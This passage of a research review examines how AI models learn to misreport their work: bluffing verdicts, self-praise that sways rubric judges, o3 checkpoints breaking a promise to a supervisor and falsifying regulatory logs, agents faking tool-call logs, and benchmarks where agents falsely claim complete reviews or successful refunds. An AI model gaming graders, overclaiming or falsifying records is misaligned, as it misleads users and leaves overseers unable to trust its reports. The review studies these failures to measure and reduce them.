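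A false verdict is a misreport only if the model had evidence against it, and there is some sign that it did for the logic puzzles. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to separate puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion doesn't. When they applied the same probe to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although the models gave nearly all the puzzles the same verdict. The models' internal activity still contained information about whether a conclusion followed, but their verdicts no longer reflected it. The result covers one small model on one kind of puzzle, and it does not show that the model intended to mislead anyone.

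All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result rests on a single run.

### Answers that certify themselves

No program can check the answer when the task is to write an essay, give medical advice or explain science. Developers often have a second language model grade the answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. The reward is roughly the share of points this judge awards. The model being trained does not grade itself, but its answer can include claims about its own quality, and the judge may count them toward the score.

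In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately rewarded self-praise. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions from HealthBench, a test published by OpenAI. One copy earned only the rubric score. Another also earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found explicit self-praise in the answer. In the copy with the bonus, self-praise became more common and the HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The score of the copy without the bonus rose to 47.4. Because the copies started out identical, the difference of about 11 points is due to the bonus, apart from random variation between runs.

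On a second set of tasks, which tested how well the model followed instructions, it took about 480 updates to start praising its own answers, so a short experiment could easily miss the habit. It learned to exploit a bonus for certain words after about 116. The model could already praise itself, and did so 95% of the time when told to. But in the first 60 updates, self-praise was more common in answers that failed the task than in those that succeeded, so the reward for succeeding discouraged it. Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses for a tone and a format, and in two of their eight combinations of bonus and task, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

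Another team, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), found in *OPD Before RL* that a real judge rewarded such claims without a deliberate bonus. They compared two ways of preparing a small model before reinforcement learning on science questions. In the first, the small model learned to imitate sample answers that a larger "teacher" model had written with the rubric in view. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its choice of each next word closer to the teacher's. Both versions then trained with the same rubric reward and judge.

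After 600 updates, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or of meeting the rubric in 75.2% of the imitation model's answers, compared with 1.7% of the distilled model's. On a question asking for a derivation in statistical physics, the imitation model's answer claimed to have presented the derivation, to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The distilled model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

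The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

| | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then rubric reward | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation, then rubric reward | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Since only three-quarters of the imitation model's answers were regraded, those answers lost about 0.57 each on average.

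Both models faced the same reward, so the gap between 75.2% and 1.7% comes from differences the models already had when this training began. That makes it the training counterpart of a selection effect, not a measure of an incentive effect. The reward still played a part, since the claims became more common as the imitation model trained. *OPD Before RL* suggests that the first such claims may have come from the teacher, which was told to maximise its score and may have included them in its sample answers. When the teacher did not have that instruction, the imitation model instead learned to write outlines, such as a note to give a numerical example, in place of the content itself. By the 896th update, the outline rule flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

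The exact size of these falls is uncertain. On held-out questions from the same collection, another judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave two imitation models 0.68 and 0.82 even when instructed to ignore unsupported claims. These scores were for different answers, though, and GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with a panel of three stronger models and found that it wrongly credited about 20% of all the science criteria it judged.

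They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and tracked the criteria it began to credit during training. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. In some of the rejected cases, the required statement was missing from the answer and the judge had inferred it from context. A model can therefore earn credit for missing content without claiming to have included it.

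### Self-grading that improved the work

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where training worked even though the model supplied its own reward. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, and the model itself judged whether its answers met each criterion. They then tested it on the 1,000 hardest conversations, with GPT-4.1 as an outside judge.

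| Training of Qwen3-32B | Score on the hardest conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.147 |
| Fixed copy of the model as judge | 0.446 |
| Current model as judge | 0.486 and 0.500 |

The two scores in the last row come from runs with different amounts of randomness in the grading. Letting the judge change along with the model did no visible harm and may have helped a little. Ye and colleagues also compared the model's grading with physicians' judgements during training and found that agreement did not decline.

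The model was still a generous judge. Before training, it scored its own answers to the hardest conversations at 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect training, which compares each answer with others to the same question. If four answers deserve 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the judge adds 0.14 to each, the best is still 0.15 above the average. Generosity affects what the model learns only if the model can get more of it by changing its answer.

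The scores may overstate how broadly the answers improved. The outside judge used the same kind of rubric as the training. The answers became more complete, but they also became longer and communication got worse. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a stronger judge, models that graded against the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that judged overall quality without a rubric preferred the original model's. Ye and colleagues did not report a test without a rubric.

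### Why self-grading worked in one case

| Experiment | What earned the reward | Could training reinforce the favourable verdict itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting | The model's own grade | Yes | Grades rose and summaries got worse |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | An unchecked verdict | Yes | Bluffing when honest attempts paid too little |
| *OPD Before RL* | Another model's marks | Yes, when the answer contained it | Claims replaced content after imitation |
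| Ye and colleagues | The model's own marks on separate criteria | No | Outside score rose |

It seems to matter less whether the model judges itself than whether training can reinforce its verdict. In Africa and Ting's experiment, training reinforced high grades along with the rest of the model's output. Ye and colleagues had the model mark its medical answers in separate calls and trained it only on the answers, so no update directly rewarded a generous mark. The model could still have become more lenient by accident, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the marks, so the comparison with physicians is important.

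The criteria also affect how freely a judge can grade. A judge asked "How good is this summary?" can give almost any grade. A physician's criterion might instead be whether the answer tells a patient with neck pain to seek help if numbness develops, and a judge can check whether that advice is there.

Specific criteria are not enough on their own, because the science questions in *OPD Before RL* had them too. Both studies used Qwen3-32B as the judge, but in *OPD Before RL* it marked all the criteria in a single pass without giving explanations, while Ye and colleagues had it consider one criterion at a time. When *OPD Before RL* had the judge quote its evidence, the judge withdrew most of the credit it had given, so the weakness came largely from the original marking instructions.

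The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which factor matters most. Ye and colleagues' model was at least four times as large as any of the models that learned to inflate, bluff or certify themselves, and it may have improved because it could do the work honestly. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, it may have started with a higher *p*.

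## What frontier models do when they believe a grader rewards completion

Suppose a developer rewards models when their programs pass a set of tests. One model has learned to write working programs, and another has learned to produce whatever the grader will score highly. As long as working programs score highest, both models write the same programs, so the developer cannot tell them apart. They behave differently only when something else would score higher, such as a false claim that the job is done.

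In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in a model far more capable than those in the experiments above. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, collaborated on the study. They mainly studied o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers. The researchers worked with *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

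Here, a model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Saying that a model "believes" a claim means only that it answers questions and acts as if the claim were true.

Sometimes the chain of thought makes reward-seeking obvious. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on such a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its actions. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 frequently reasoned about what a test would reward. Yet within most individual tests, it took covert actions about as often whether or not it showed signs of recognising a test of its alignment.

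Researchers could instead state the grading rule in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but a capable model may disbelieve the rule or treat it as a trap. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a coding task in which the grader's and the user's preferences conflicted, the model reasoned that it was being tested and wrote the code the user preferred.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

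The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of material. They had a language model write thousands of invented blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers. In one experiment, about 4,600 documents implied that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code, and another 4,600 implied that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets and a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.

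The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how AI models behave, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them.

If the copies use double quotes in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

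The two sets of documents must conflict. In earlier trials, the researchers gave each model documents about only one party's preference, and the models assumed that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. If a model has read that the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader wants, a move towards the grader's choice cannot be an attempt to please the leadership.

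To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, so the method detected the effect of the training. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

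### A promise to the supervisor

In the honesty experiments, the documents described an agent that could not finish its task without breaking a rule. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while the leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to complete a programming task with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues ran about 300 attempts for each combination of checkpoint and belief.

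| Checkpoint of o3 | Promise broken when the grader was believed to reward completion | Promise broken when the grader was believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages have less room to change near 0 and 100, so comparing the odds is also useful. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the early checkpoint, and almost 70 times as high at the late checkpoint.

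In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that an unfinished task would fail the grader's tests, planned to make the promise and break it, and did so without telling the user. The promise was a misreport because it contradicted a plan the model had already written down. The percentages also count promises that a model made sincerely and later broke, which are not misreports.

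In a second task, called log falsification, the model has to file regulatory records, but the readings exceed a permitted limit and it faces penalties unless it changes them. This task leaves less doubt than the first because the model can see the true readings, so a falsified record contradicts evidence it has. Højmark and colleagues found that, as with the promise, the model's beliefs about the grader made little difference at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one. The instructions for this task push the model hard towards a goal, so its rates of falsification are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

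### How the model behaved before the documents

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at about the same rate before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that it lied because it had learned that lying is rewarded. Believing that the grader rewards completion left the rate roughly unchanged, while believing that the grader rewards honesty cut it by almost 80 points.

There are three possible reasons why believing that graders reward completion added so little. The late checkpoint may already have acted as if they do, in which case the documents added nothing new. The rate of broken promises also had little room to rise. Finally, the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made both copies of the model more honest, regardless of who the documents described as wanting honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed broken promises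 well below their original rate, including the set in which the grader rewards completion.

If that also happened at the late checkpoint, the belief in rewarded completion had an effect that does not show up in the comparison with the original rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that documents about honesty with no mention of a grader would have cut the late checkpoint's rate to 50%. Then the belief in rewarded completion would have raised the rate by 37 points, and the belief in rewarded honesty would have lowered it by 41. Training a third copy on such documents would test this. The 78-point gap between the first two copies stands either way, because both read about honesty.

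The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished, so obedience to the leadership cannot explain its honesty. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a reward-seeking model may behave well only while it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. The experiment did not test what the late checkpoint would do if it believed nobody was grading it.

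### Two stages of one training run

On the promise task, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the reward but not the reward itself, so the 78-point gap is not an incentive effect. The gap shows that the late checkpoint acted on the reward it expected, but not that its training made it do so.

The gap rose from 16 to 78 points, which suggests that training contributed. However, the late checkpoint was also more capable, and any other change during training could have affected its behaviour. A direct test would train two copies of the early checkpoint, rewarding one for every task that appeared finished and the other for honest admissions of failure as well, and then compare their reports.

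The researchers ruled out some other explanations in their coding-style experiments, which used four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. One was that later checkpoints respond more strongly to any documents. If so, the gap should also have grown when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. Those gaps changed comparatively little on average, while the grader's advantage over all three grew. But on tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, its advantage over users probably shrank.

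Later checkpoints may also remember the documents better. All the checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the late one mentioned them more often while working. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap in favour of the grader still grew. This check is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 sets of tasks.

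These checks cover quotation marks and similar choices, not promises. The early checkpoint's behaviour on the promise task changed, so it clearly learned something from the documents. But it may have picked up the emphasis on honesty without connecting it to the grader.

### Models that had learned to cheat on tests

Højmark and colleagues also compared models before and after training with a reward known to be exploitable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the tests passed, and both models learned to alter the tests. Exploiting a reward in this way is called *reward hacking*.

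| Model | Gap favouring the grader before this training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gaps come from a choice between two ways of writing a list in code, averaged over the grader's three rivals. They fit Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the habit more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

This is better evidence of an incentive effect than the o3 comparison, because it tests the same models before and after training with a known reward. But it has no control group of copies trained on tests they couldn't alter, so we can't tell whether the exploitable reward widened the gap or whether any reinforcement learning on code would have. The choice also doesn't involve honesty, so a wider gap shows that the models are more sensitive to the grader, not that they make more false reports.

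Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b version that had learned to alter tests did so in only 2% of attempts at an impossible task, the same rate as the ordinary version. It still cheated more often in other ways, making the impossible test pass in 39% of attempts, compared with the ordinary version's 16%.

### From the checkpoint to the released model

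The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and OpenAI released none of them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that on log falsification, without any invented documents, the late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts and the released o3 in 0.7%. The 87% rate of broken promises therefore does not show how often o3 deceived its users.

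The same comparison does not show why the released model behaved better. Reasoning about how the task was graded or monitored fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or learned not to write such reasoning down. Such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on a different test, which measured whether the model would falsely claim to have solved an impossible programming problem.

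Some evidence also suggests that safety training does not remove a model's sensitivity to its grader. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader by 33 points, and a commenter on the researchers' forum post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, pointed out that this model had been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw reasoning about rewards increase again when safety-trained models received further capabilities training, though they did not study this in depth.

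In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, written rules that included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, to see whether it would keep following the rules. Without the rules, the same training raised the model's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. The versions that had learned the rules also learned to cheat on such problems, even when the researchers continued to reward rule-following alongside the programming tasks. On short writing tasks unlike those in the training, however, these versions still cheated less than the model without the rules.

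This evidence is related to the o3 result but does not replicate it. Højmark and colleagues have published their documents, so others can repeat the method on openly available models, but repeating the main experiment would require OpenAI's checkpoints. The method may also stop working, because the researchers say in the forum discussion that they expect more capable models to get better at noticing that the documents are false. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs.

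### Graders that can be fooled

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it had not. OpenAI links these false reports to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It adds that some deception may instead come from deceptive text the model learns from before reinforcement learning.

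The explanation is plausible, since Bottman and Oblomkov's small models learned to bluff when an unchecked verdict earned enough. But OpenAI did not report retraining o3 with a grader that was harder to fool, so its account of where the false claims came from remains a diagnosis. (Its attempt to fix the problem in GPT-5, by rewarding admissions of failure, is a better test, and a later section describes it.)

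In the part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. That seems to conflict with this account, because if graders rarely rewarded tricks, training had few to reinforce. Both could be true if the researchers also missed the false reports that fooled the graders, or if o3 picked up the habit at another stage.

An older experiment did vary the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win the approval of human evaluators, and the models became better at persuading the evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with a reward that persuasion could not affect, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test.

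Under this second reward, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward gave the question-answering model no incentive to explain its answers well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark its answers as "unsure". This matches Lang and colleagues' distinction between how good a model's behaviour is and how good it looks to someone who sees only part of it. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by approval alone could have missed most of the improvement in correctness, or mistaken it for a decline.

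## AI agents' reports compared with logs of their work

The evaluators in that experiment had little evidence besides the models' finished answers. When the model is an agent, the software that runs it usually logs every command the agent issues, every file it opens and every result it gets back. Anyone with access to the log can compare it with the agent's final report.

Few workplaces have a record like an AI agent's log. The salesperson's employer can count dispatches but cannot tell whether she telephoned the 40 customers on her list. An agent's log provides the same kind of evidence as the dialled numbers in the call-centre experiment, but it covers the whole job. It also contains the text the model received, so a researcher knows what evidence the agent had when it wrote its report.

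An agent *overclaims* when its final report describes work that its own log shows it did not do. A researcher can identify an overclaim by comparing the report with the log, without guessing what the agent intended. If an agent writes that it read 240 files and its log contains text from only one, the claim is false and the agent had evidence against it. An agent that opens half of a program's files but writes that it read them all has also overclaimed, even if it found every fault in the program.

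Comparing an agent's report with a log of its work is useful only if the agent cannot alter the log. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. METR, which tests frontier AI models, investigated. According to the summary in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026), agents that expected the scorer to inspect their logs tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

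### Reviews that stopped early

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The agents audited the security of a billing service, reviewed a cloud configuration, decided whether a payments program was ready for release, vetted mathematical proofs and planned a software team's next round of work. Each collection held 100 to 519 files that counted towards the results. The tools worked. The prompts did not encourage cheating, and they asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review.

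Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

The test for whether an agent had opened a file was lenient. A file counted as opened if any tool output included a single line found in no other file, so a keyword search that printed one such line was enough. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines, and the researchers still counted that review as complete.

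Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Skipping files is not in itself a misreport, since reading selectively can be a sensible way to review. A language model judge then compared each incomplete review with the list of unopened files. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, which make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, misleading.

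| Model | Left files unopened | Of those: claimed full review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but it includes both explicit overclaims and reports that mislead without stating anything false. For example, one agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them. The sentence would probably mislead a reader, but it is consistent with the log, so it is not an overclaim. Agents made explicit overclaims in 409 runs, or 36% of the total. Counting only these also changes the ranking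 of models. Grok-4.6 has by far the lowest rate of explicit overclaims, but two-thirds of its reports on incomplete reviews didn't mention the gap.

In one run of the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In another run, Claude Opus 5 correctly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

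These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Repeating each of the five tasks twenty times makes its result more precise but does not make the set of tasks more representative.

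The judge was another Claude model, Opus 4.8. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report contained a false claim or only an omission. This shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was accurate, because a judge that misread a certain phrase would probably do so all eight times.

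### What the reader of the brief would miss

Each collection contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

The extra misses came mostly from the unread files, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and only 2% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (77%), partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, whose defects were harder to spot. But a reader who is wrongly told that a review is complete may release the program, when they would have known to look further if the agent had admitted the gap.

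Opening a file did not guarantee that an agent checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign the proof off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, without the error. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Counting opened files cannot detect such false claims.

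### Handing the reading to subagents

An agent can pass parts of a job to *subagents*, which work separately and report back to it. In a further experiment, six Claude and GPT models did the same five tasks with subagents either forbidden or required.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Opened every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted a gap | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading about a gap | 276 | 183 |
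| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |

Subagents also raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty, because the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose (last row of the table). However, the number of misleading reviews fell by a third. Their share rose because the number of incomplete reviews in which the agent admitted the gaps fell by more than a third.

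The two percentages also describe different sets of reviews. When subagents were required, agents completed many reviews they would otherwise have left unfinished, and those may have been the ones in which they would have admitted the gap. The higher percentage may therefore reflect a change in the group being measured, as with Safelite's sick leave.

Subagents also make it less clear what evidence the main agent had. If a subagent falsely reports that it read its share of the files and the main agent repeats the claim, the main agent is like the salesperson who enters an order without knowing it is forged. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

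But this cannot explain most of the overclaims in the main test. Claude Opus 5, the GPT models and Gemini used no subagents there. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 did, but they falsely claimed a full review more often without subagents (74% of incomplete reviews) than with them (56%).

### Broken tools, failed bookings and developers' complaints

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that, unlike those in OverclaimBench, were impossible to complete. In each task, a tool was broken, a file was missing or a document lacked the information needed. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents failed to mention it in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

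When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, agents invented the file and passed it off as real 45% of the time on average. Agents that labelled the invented file as synthetic counted as honest. Some logs leave little doubt about what evidence the agents had. In one, a search for a drug's dose found nothing, and the agent then reported a specific dose.

The instructions contributed to these false reports. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, the share of unreported failures in three models fell from 88–95% to 48–73%.

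*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with what had happened in a database. In simulated customer service, eight models failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. In 36% of the failures, the agent told the customer that the job was done, for instance by claiming to have paid a refund that was not in the database. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

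This *false success* is broader than an overclaim, because an agent that changes the wrong booking and reports the change may have seen nothing to contradict its report. Advani also examined older models on tasks such as managing email and payments, where the agent records its own verdict of success or failure. Among failed runs with a recorded verdict, excluding agent designs that always record success, 76% had recorded success.

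In telephone support, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures, compared with 45% for airlines and 47% for shops. The simulated customer in telephone support could check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims. But Advani tested only one setting with such a customer, with 15 false claims, and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

He also tested whether language models could spot false successes by reading the logs. Even the best judge ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one in only 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the pair was a false success and an honestly reported failure, the judges rated the honest report as the worse failure in at least 70% of pairs, although neither agent had completed its task. If a developer used such a judge as a grader, training would favour the false claim, so giving a grader the log is not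 enough if the agent's closing message sways it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of ordinary use in which software developers worked with coding agents. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That is about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions, although some sessions may contain several. The count leaves out false reports that developers didn't notice or didn't complain about.

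| Study | Rate of false or misleading reports | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 53% explicit overclaims | Reviews with unopened files |
| Guo and colleagues | 62.5% unreported failures | Tasks with a broken reading tool |
| Advani | 36% false successes | Failed customer-service tasks |
| Tang and colleagues | 23% inaccurate self-reports | Episodes in which a developer objected |

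A user's risk of getting a false report depends on both how often the agent falls short and how it reports falling short, so none of these figures measures that risk by itself. In Advani's customer-service data, false successes made up only 6% of all runs because the agents completed most tasks.

### Whether false reports are becoming rarer

Tang and colleagues found that developers made fewer objections overall per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of those objections concerned inaccurate self-reports. These trends don't show whether false reports became more or less frequent. For example, if objections had fallen from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share about false reports rose from 20% to 25%, objections about false reports would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

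The rise in the share of episodes with inaccurate self-reports is also uncertain. When Tang and colleagues examined code editors and command-line tools separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. The share was higher for command-line agents, which became more common in the later months, so part of the overall rise may reflect the changing mix of tools.

Developers have started to measure the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, which describe tests of each model at its release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. These are self-reported metrics in the sense used here, because the developer chooses the tests and benefits from a good result. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned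 to me* (April 2026), writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 misled him more often than he had expected from their system cards. He attributes this partly to his own unusual use of the models and partly to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measures, and adds that commercial incentives may have contributed.

In OverclaimBench, more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no less likely to mislead once they had left files unopened. The three GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete reviews, although OpenAI had already begun training models to admit failure. Without results for earlier models on the same tasks, it is unclear whether the rate had fallen.

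Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing large tasks. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expects it to persist longest in work that experts find hard to check.

### Why agents overclaim

Greenblatt calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model makes its work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it. On large, loosely specified projects, Opus 4.5 often skipped parts of the work and then said it had finished, with a long list of achievements and sometimes a row of tick marks. It tended to skip parts that were both difficult and hard to check. Its write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that the work was complete.

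He suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping work that might visibly fail and not mentioning that they skipped it. He doubts that the models pursue a coherent plan to deceive, and says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He bases his account mainly on his own experience giving models unusually hard projects, and he concedes that some of his examples may reflect the models' limited ability.

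METR's 2026 findings, as described by Smyth and colleagues, support the same conclusion. METR documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. The effort-and-inflation model would predict this, because real output takes more effort on hard tasks while claiming success does not. Advani's older models, by contrast, recorded a smaller share of their failures as successes on the hardest tasks (70%) than on the easiest (88%). This does not directly contradict METR, because a model may fail so much more often on hard tasks that its false claims still become more common overall.

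Carelessness is a simpler explanation. An agent may never compare the files it opened with the files it was given. Its log contains no message that 59 files remain unread, so the agent would have to work that out. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. When a tool failed, agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure; when it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the instructions to name a failure state cut dishonest responses to about a tenth.

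Guo and colleagues' results fit this less well. The broken tools in their study returned error messages, yet most agents didn't report the problem. Explicitly telling models not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment in three of them from 64–83% to 25–50%, a much smaller improvement. The agents had to answer in a fixed format, which may explain some of the difference.

If agents misreport their coverage only by mistake, they should sometimes understate it as well as overstate it. OverclaimBench cannot show whether they do, because it groups together all runs that opened every file, regardless of what the agent wrote about its coverage. In Greenblatt's experience, a model that had said it was finished would immediately admit it was not when asked whether it had followed all its instructions. The model had access to this information, but it could have either failed to check or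 concealed what it knew.

Models can also lose track of their work when a task approaches the limit on how much text they can handle at once. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before that limit. But the files for the security audit filled only 3.5% of the smallest limit among the proprietary models, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and claimed to have read them all. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4% of their episodes to lost context, although they could not determine a cause for almost half of the inaccurate self-reports.

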